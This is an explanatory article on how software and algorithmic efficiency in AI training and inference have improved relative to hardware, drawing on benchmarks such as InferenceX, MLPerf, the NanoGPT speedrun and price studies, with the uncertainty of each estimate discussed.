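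Batching also involves a tradeoff between a GPU's total output and the speed each user gets. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that repeatedly tests language models on many kinds of chips. In one setup from its *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, which made each token about 30 times as expensive.

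### Speculative decoding and smaller weights

A network normally has to produce a single user's tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a small, fast network guess the next few tokens, which the large network then checks in one pass. Since the chip spends most of its time reading weights, checking four tokens takes little longer than producing one. The program keeps the guesses up to the first mistake, which it replaces with the large network's choice. When the large network picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a correction step ensures that guessing doesn't change those probabilities.

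If each guess has a chance a of being right and the small network proposes k tokens, then on average:

tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With three guessed tokens and a 70% chance of accepting each, a pass produces 2.5 tokens on average. At 57%, it produces 2.1. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that fixing a rounding bug in the serving program SGLang raised acceptance by about 13 percentage points.

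The guesses made in speculative decoding add almost no time while the arithmetic units are partly idle. A large batch keeps those units busy, so wrong guesses take time away from other users. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that speculative decoding helped small batches but tended to slow large ones.

Compressing the weights also helps most when reading them is the bottleneck. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the reading time to about a quarter, even if the chip expands the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. Simple rounding can make the network less accurate, so engineers use methods such as GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues published in 2022. GPTQ rounds the weights in small groups and, after each group, adjusts the remaining weights to offset as much of the error as possible, as measured on a sample of text. The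 researchers compressed a network with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight with little loss of accuracy, and it generated text about 3.25 times as fast on A100s.

With large batches, smaller weights alone don't help much. The arithmetic also has to use numbers with fewer bits, which means rounding the signals that pass between layers. For DeepSeek-V4, the SGLang developers reduced the signals in the expert layers from 8 bits to 4, with a loss of accuracy that PyTorch describes as negligible.

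### Splitting a network across chips

Large networks don't fit on one GPU, so engineers have to divide them. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes the main options. Each chip can hold a slice of every matrix, which lets all the chips work on the same token, but they have to combine their results at every layer. In a sparse network, each chip can instead hold different experts, and the network routes each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it. Engineers can also put a full copy of the network on each group of chips, which requires little communication, but every group then has to read all the weights.

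Operators often use separate GPUs for reading prompts and for writing answers. On a shared GPU, a long new prompt delays the next token for everyone else. Patel and colleagues found that separating the two jobs raised output per GPU at almost every speed they tested on NVIDIA's chips.

Splitting a network across chips also speeds up a single copy, because each chip has fewer weights to read, but delays limit the gain. SemiAnalysis considers GLM-5, a sparse Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight B200s. Together the chips can read 64 terabytes per second, and each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes of 4-bit weights, which would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. With short prompts, the fastest conventional setup in the benchmark reached only 256.

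Most of the gap arises because a conventional program runs thousands of small routines one after another, and each takes time to set up and pass on its results. TileRT, a newer program, combines them into one routine that stays on the GPU. It reached 494 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, about a third of what the memory bandwidth would allow at that size. But it could serve only one user at a time, and engineers have to rebuild much of it for each new kind of network.

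### Gains on the same chips

The best test of software progress is to run the same network on the same chip at two different times. The industry benchmark MLPerf allows this comparison because companies submit new results every few months. NVIDIA compared GB300 results from two rounds six months apart. InferenceX provides similar comparisons over shorter periods.

| Chip | Network | Period | Speedup | Source |
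|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, with time limits | six months to April 2026 | 2.77 | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, no time limits | six months to April 2026 | 1.68 | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, with time limits | six months to April 2026 | 1.52 | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, no time limits | six months to April 2026 | 1.21 | NVIDIA |
| B200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | up to about 2 | Patel and colleagues |
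| H200 | DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | none | Patel and colleagues |
| B200 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | about 1.7 | Shan and colleagues |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 2.1 to 2.6 | PyTorch |
| MI355X (AMD) | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April to May 2026 | over 100 | Shan and colleagues |

The hundredfold gain is so large mostly because the software was very slow at first. When DeepSeek-V4 came out, AMD's chip could run it at only one or two tokens per second for each user, because many of the routines the model needed were missing or broken. AMD's engineers replaced the slow substitutes for these routines and switched the expert weights from 8 bits to 4. Shan and colleagues found that the first update brought the largest percentage gain.

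The fivefold gain on the GB300 in PyTorch's article comes from comparing an April version without speculative decoding to a June version with it. The table gives the gains when both versions use it or neither does. A company running the model would see the fivefold gain if it had not used speculative decoding before, but much of that gain would come from turning on a known technique.

The MLPerf figures come from a vendor, which picks comparisons that favour its products, as The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns. The GB300 was also new in the earlier round. The gains were largest for DeepSeek-R1, a sparse network with many experts to spread across chips, in tests that required quick answers. They were smallest for Llama 3.1, an older and simpler network, in tests that let the chip process requests in any order. NVIDIA attributes the gains to faster routines, fewer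 separate routines, and a more even division of work among the GPUs.

The H200 had been in use for longer, and Patel and colleagues say it did not improve because it was already close to its theoretical peak for this task. Judging by these figures, software often doubles the output of a new chip or a new kind of network within a few months, and then progress slows. Multiplying such gains over several years would be misleading, because each new chip or network starts again with immature software.

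### AI systems that optimise code

Much of this work consists of trying many versions of a routine and timing them, which AI systems can do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version, and builds on the best ones. It sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%. This shortened the whole training run by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken about a twentieth of the time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention routine by up to 32%.

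*AVO* (2026), which applies AI agents to the same kind of search, describes FlashAttention-4 as so well optimised that improving it further takes deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging. SemiAnalysis finds that AI coding agents speed up tuning when engineers already know the general design, but new designs still need expert judgement.

Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test in which its own models have to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

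The improvement between the two models is large, but a company could not expect its own training runs to become 52 times as fast. The test program trains a small network on CPUs instead of GPUs, and its starting code is very inefficient. A large training run uses code that experts have already tuned, and it has to coordinate thousands of GPUs. Engineers also can't test every change by repeating a run that takes months. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure skill at optimising code more than the room for improvement in real training.

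### How much is left

Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 70% for utilisation in machine-learning training, compared with 5 to 20% for common supercomputer programs. In its paper on PaLM, Google estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 had reached about 21% in 2020 and reported 46% for PaLM in 2022. Meta's utilisation for Llama 3.1 was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, and it fell to 38% when Meta trained on very long texts.

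Number formats complicate the comparison. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. By the training rule, each GPU averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s. That is 35% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers but only 17% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic.

For a fixed chip, number format and amount of arithmetic, the largest possible gain is:

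remaining speedup = 1 ÷ utilisation

A run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Reaching the 75% that the best attention routine achieved on an H100 would make it 1.9 times as fast, but a whole training run is much harder to optimise than one routine. Cannell thought B was doubling every year. At that rate, the full factor of 2.5 would be used up in about 16 months.

Programs that write text for a few users have more room to speed up, because they often use less than 1% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. But a single copy that produces one token at a time is limited by how fast the chip can read the weights. With 8-bit weights, TileRT could become about three times as fast before reaching that limit. Only better hardware, smaller weights or more accurate guessing could speed it up beyond that.

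## Algorithms that need less computation for the same ability

Cannell's B leaves out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which come from changing the network, the way it learns or the text it learns from. Researchers express these gains as a ratio of training compute, which is the total number of operations in a training run:

efficiency gain = compute needed before ÷ compute needed now, for the same performance

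A method that reaches the same test score with half the operations has an efficiency gain of 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies this gain by the compute a training run uses and calls the result effective compute. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as the old ones therefore has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Measuring the gain

The most direct way to measure progress is to train old and new networks and compare them. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the same accuracy took 44 times less compute, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* recounts. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7-fold a year.

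The result of this method depends on the choice of target. If the target is easy, old networks can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. If the target is hard, an old network might need an impossible amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They started with one that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

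loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. This B is unrelated to Cannell's B.

The researchers then assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable over time:

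effective parameters = N × e^(g × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(h × years)

A year later, a network can reach the same loss with e^g times fewer parameters and e^h times fewer tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two savings multiply:

annual gain = e^(g + h)

Suppose a year of progress makes each parameter and each token 1.7 times as effective. The network from the first section, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, could then be replaced by one of the same ability with about 590 million parameters and 11.8 billion tokens. The computation needed for training would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 2.9.

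The researchers fitted the formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 64 and 1.5 times a year.

Their model assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any one time. But the laboratories with the best methods may also have used the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of methods and compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten.

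### Changes to the network

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 that Whitfill questioned. In experiments called ablations, they replaced one part of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers passing between layers in a steady range, and the optimiser, the rule for how far to adjust each weight. Most changes brought less than a twofold gain.

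The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, made the network 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common choice for language models before transformers appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and has to store everything it needs from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps numbers for each earlier token and can use any of them directly.

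To see how the gap changes with scale, the researchers trained networks of both kinds with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They subtracted the loss that no amount of training can remove and fitted a power law to the rest:

removable loss = c ÷ computeˢ

A network with a larger s improves faster as compute grows. If the old design has the exponent s₁ and the new one s₂, then setting their losses equal shows how the gain depends on the old design's compute:

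efficiency gain = constant × compute^(1 − s₁/s₂)

When two models have equal exponents, the gain from one over the other is the same at every scale. The transformer's exponent was larger than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with scale. At a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at the better loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. Replacing the modern transformer's other main parts with older versions barely changed its exponent, so the newer parts gave roughly the same gain at every scale tested.

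Sparse networks need less computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In each sparse layer, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mistral Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, so training it takes about a twentieth of the operations that a dense network of the same total size would need.

The efficiency gain is much smaller than 20, because a sparse network usually performs worse than a dense one with the same total number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues used an estimate of 2 from earlier studies and didn't test sparse networks. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests 3 for a highly tuned design such as DeepSeek-V3.

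A brain-scale network with 10¹⁴ parameters, 5% of them active, could be trained on as much text as Llama 3 with about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, instead of the 9.4 × 10²⁷ calculated earlier. It would have as many parameters as the low estimate of the brain's connections, but would probably be less capable than a dense network of the same size.

Other changes reduce the memory a transformer needs for long texts. Attention has many parallel units, called heads, and in the original design each head stores its own set of numbers in the key-value cache for every token. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, all the heads share one set, which saves a lot of memory but makes the network less accurate. In grouped-query attention, a few heads share each set. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 heads sharing 8 sets, so the cache takes 131 kilobytes per token instead of 524. Multi-head latent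 attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores a compressed version from which the network computes each head's numbers.

According to Byrnes, the later designs recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping the cache small. He considers them important but found no way to express their value as a gain in training efficiency. They mainly make it practical to train and run networks on longer texts, which a comparison of short training runs would not show.

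### Network size and training text

With a fixed budget, a larger network has to learn from less text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps:

a × A ÷ Nᵃ = b × B ÷ Dᵇ

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after a network that DeepMind trained to test it.

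The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting more of the extra compute into parameters. Later researchers traced this error partly to the small networks in its experiments and partly to a parameter count that left out the table of numbers representing the tokens. The error hardly matters at small scale, where the two rules give similar results. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it brings a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. They assume that developers followed the first rule and then switched to the second, which is unclear for many models.

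Developers also learned to choose better training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. Newer collections start from much more of the web, and some developers use a small network to predict which pages will be most useful for training.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the effects of better text and better networks, using one public network design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the trained networks on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest computing budget, newer text brought a gain of 12 and newer network designs a gain of 3.7.

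Together, the newest text and design improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or 15 over six years. Multiplying their separate gains, 12 and 3.7, would give 44, which again overstates the total.

According to the paper, careful selection of text may matter less for large networks, which have room for lower-quality text and need far more text overall. The choice of benchmark also affected the result. The Pile did worse than the kind of text used to train GPT-2, probably because it contains a lot of computer code, patents and legal opinions, which help little with general questions in English.

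Hans Gundlach, the lead author of the study of LSTMs and transformers, is less convinced that data quality explains so much. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he notes that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one test using fewer than 10 billion tokens, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. But OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, which is inefficient. Gundlach estimates that better text accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4 for the same amount of text.

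### Distillation and catch-up progress

Developers can use a large trained network to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but the large network can supply a probability for every possible token. If it gives "sofa" 40% and "couch" 35%, the small network learns from a single example that both words fit. Developers can also have the large network write text or solve problems and use the results as training data.

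DistilBERT, an early example, had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, the network it learned from. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and needed only 3% as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI. This more than 30-fold reduction excludes the compute for training BERT, which had to come first. Training both networks took slightly more compute than training BERT alone.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an existing network can do. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best networks that comes from better algorithms rather than more compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's output through distillation, which helps followers more than leaders. Followers also know that the goal is possible and often roughly how to reach it.

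*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. The scores come from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to find the rate of decline.

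The median gain across the levels was 16 times a year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was almost 60 times. Results for individual levels ranged from about 2 times a year at a score of 50, where he had only two models, to about 30,000 times at a score of 45. After considering other evidence, he expected a gain of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

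In the comments on the full version of the post, one reader objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to compensate for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. The same reader raised other problems that are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, and test questions can leak into the training text. Newer models also do more reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

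### Progress among the best models

To measure progress closer to the frontier, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a single scale of ability. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so the researchers linked 38 of them through models that had taken several. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and this formula:

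score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope shows how quickly the score rises around that point.

The next step was to separate better algorithms from larger training runs:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here b measures the quality of the methods and data, and k shows how much ability rises with compute. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models. The members of each family differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

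annual gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to leave it out, and their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each point instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

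### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that avoids many of these statistical problems because every entrant has the same task. Entrants use eight H100s to train a 124-million-parameter language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed collection of text falls to 3.28. The fastest run wins, and each record comes with its code.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the 77 records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and programs accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for a factor of 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented for a factor of 1.6.

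One of the inventions was an optimiser called Muon. Ordinary optimisers adjust each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Developers later used Muon to train much larger networks, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

To separate better algorithms from faster code, Gundlach asked AI systems to estimate the number of FLOP in each record run. He found that almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations. Faster code contributed a factor of only about 1.1, leaving a factor of about 28 for algorithms. The starting program already used FlashAttention and other fast routines, so there was little left to gain from faster code.

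Faster code contributed more in the years before the contest. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and in 2024 Karpathy matched it for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a little more than 2 for faster code. He warns that errors in the cost and training estimates could make the factor for code much larger or eliminate it.

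The cost has fallen further since then. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figure of $73 for training a model that scores slightly higher than the original GPT-2. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, though part of it again comes from cheaper hardware.

The 31-fold speedup in less than two years overstates the pace of algorithmic progress, because the contest began with a fairly old design and the first contestants mostly added methods that others had already published. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain from algorithms over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives an improvement of about 1.6 times a year.

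Progress within the contest was also uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near that time until July. The record time fell by only about half from January 2025 to March 2026.

A separate version of the contest removes the effect of faster code by counting training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change the optimiser and a few related settings, but not the network. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked on this task for two weeks, making about 10,000 training runs and using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

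Gains on such a small network don't always carry over to larger ones. Tests on a network with 1.5 billion parameters showed similar but slightly smaller speedups. But that network is still only about a thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale.

### Why there may be no single yearly rate

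The estimates range from less than 2 times a year to about 60, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | about 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on two text collections | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, extrapolated from small experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
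| Dwarkesh Podcast | ten easy benchmarks, small networks | 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Gundlach, speedrun | loss with fixed text and similar network size | 2019–2026 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | up to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | repeating existing scores | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

More fundamentally, a gain can depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352 times, Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7 times, and all the changes that work equally well at every scale give only 2.6 times. Together they give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. With a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20 times.

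An efficiency gain can therefore appear to grow without any new invention. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a sparse transformer's advantage over an LSTM rises by 63% a year because it grows with training budgets, which increase by a factor of 4.1 a year. The sparse transformer's advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the measured annual progress is 63% or zero, depending on which older design the researcher uses for comparison.

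Byrnes argues that calling the first figure algorithmic progress is misleading, since nobody improved the algorithm during those years. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself and Chinchilla scaling, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The larger figure is a real saving compared with training an LSTM of equal ability, but no developer today would consider training one.

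The evidence for such strong scale dependence is still limited. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 assumes that the same trend holds over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers. And when *Algorithmic progress in language models* let the exponents in its formula change over time, the changes were close to zero. However, that test relied on results from many laboratories with different methods, so it might have missed a real effect.

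*Rethinking LLM Advancement* is consistent with the LSTM experiments. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) tested methods they expected to help mainly at large scale. Small networks performed worse with these methods than with the standard design, but the difference disappeared as the networks grew. The study didn't reach the sizes at which the methods should have performed better.

Scale can't explain everything, because models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both studies under his name in the table, thinks better data is a more likely reason. His best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. But he finds the figure hard to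 reconcile with what developers have changed. It would amount to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar.

The gain from better data also depends on the test. A collection of school-level educational text can greatly reduce the training needed to answer school-level questions but do little for programming. A yearly rate averaged over many benchmarks therefore doesn't predict how much the computation needed for any particular ability will fall.

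These differences could change a brain-scale project's schedule by years. Suppose an organisation wants the ability that a dense network with 10¹⁴ parameters would have after training on as much text as Llama 3, but has only the compute that Llama 3 used. Its algorithms would need to become about 250 times more efficient. That would take about three years if efficiency grew 6 times a year, and almost twelve if it grew 1.6 times a year. The catch-up rate doesn't apply, because nobody has yet trained such a network for others to copy. The organisation also can't count the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, because the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP already assumes a transformer.

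## Why software has improved faster than hardware

In the usual comparison, software improves much faster than hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing speed, while the computation needed for a given ability falls to about a third. But published estimates of both rates vary widely. The software figure also covers only algorithmic efficiency, whereas Cannell was writing about execution efficiency.

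### The rates side by side

| What improves | Gain per year | Range of estimates | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | Which chips, prices and number formats to count |
| Execution efficiency in training | about 1.2 | 1 to 1.5 | Few published runs, all on different chips |
| Execution efficiency of a finished network on one chip | 1.2 to 2.8 in the first six months, then much less | 1 to over 100 | How poor the software was at the start |
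| Algorithmic efficiency, most studies | 1.6 to 6 | 1 to 64 | Choice of test, and dependence on scale |
| Algorithmic efficiency in matching older models | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | Few models at each score, tuning for benchmarks |

The rate of software improvement for training comes from published utilisation figures, which roughly doubled in the four years between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1. The whole increase had occurred by 2022, with PaLM.

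If B had doubled every year, as Cannell thought, it would have grown about 2,000-fold by 2026. Higher utilisation alone could have provided only about a fivefold gain. Execution efficiency has therefore probably not improved faster than chips for long, at least in training. If software has improved faster than hardware, the reason is algorithmic efficiency, which B does not include.

Most estimates show algorithms improving faster than chips, but the low ones show little or no lead. Algorithms improving 1.6 times a year gain about 110-fold in ten years, compared with 58-fold for chips improving 1.5 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates 2.8 times a year, or about 30,000-fold in ten years. Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year, which excludes the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, would put chips slightly ahead.

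### What prices show

The price of using a model provides a separate check because it reflects savings from every source. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted this formula:

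ln(cost of test) = constant + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

The coefficient c is the yearly change in the natural log of cost for models with the same score. If the cost falls to a fifth in a year, c is −ln 5. The main analysis leaves out models that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model.

The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a software engineering test, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranges from a 32-fold fall to an increase in cost.

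Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits. To remove this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in price by the improvement in chips.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
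| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, after removing chip improvements | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% interval for the last figure | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The correction for chips contains a small error. The researchers assumed that the cost of a given performance falls by 30% a year, so they divided by 1.43. The Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, so they should have divided by 1.3, which gives about 3.5. The error hardly matters, because Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 gives 3.1.

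The choice of models affects the result much more. When the researchers included every open-weight model instead of only those that improved on score or price, the software gain fell to a factor of 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA-Diamond, where a factor below 1 means no gain. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as faster answers. The threefold gain therefore applies to the models that offered the best value on the market.

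In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then used 21,024 posted prices from across the market to estimate how the price of a fixed capability changed from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. A dollar therefore bought about 1.7 times as many tokens of the same quality as a year earlier, and better chips alone could account for most of that increase.

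Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give between 1.4 and 2.4 times as many tokens. In the central estimate, the whole decline occurs in 2025, with no further fall in the first seven months of 2026. These are list prices, so they exclude discounts and include any profit the sellers make.

A price per token also misses changes in how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task, but the answer depended on the period and method:

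| Period | Central estimate, per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 326% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise | 15% fall to 475% rise |
| March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

The main problem is that the token counts come from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in an earlier version of the paper and concludes only that the data do not establish a fall.

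In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. To find that cost, it compared different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs, too few to confirm or refute the estimate.

A buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model therefore saves much more than the average listing suggests. But these savings apply only to abilities that models already have. *The Price of Progress* also found that, over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on the three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

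### Where the lead comes from

Developers can change software quickly. They can use a better training method in their next run, and a faster serving program cuts costs as soon as they install it. NVIDIA usually takes about two years to release a new generation of chips, and customers then need time to replace the old ones.

Small software improvements can also take little work. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each improvement. The Decoder reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. At that rate, the contest's 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person.

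However, a fast cycle can use up the available improvements sooner, as the stalls in the speedrun and in software for the H200 suggest. Software can keep improving faster than hardware only if many improvements remain to be found.

Many software speedups came from improving inefficient early methods. Most of the speedrun's gain, for example, came from applying existing ideas to an old design. The same thing may be happening in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Epoch AI thinks this kind of training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI used it for o1 and o3, two early reasoning models. Each new method has inefficiencies that researchers can then remove. Chip designers have fewer to remove later because they cannot change a chip after manufacturing it and have to optimise the design beforehand.

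Spending on research also grew quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Much of that computing power goes to experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to work other than the final training of released models.

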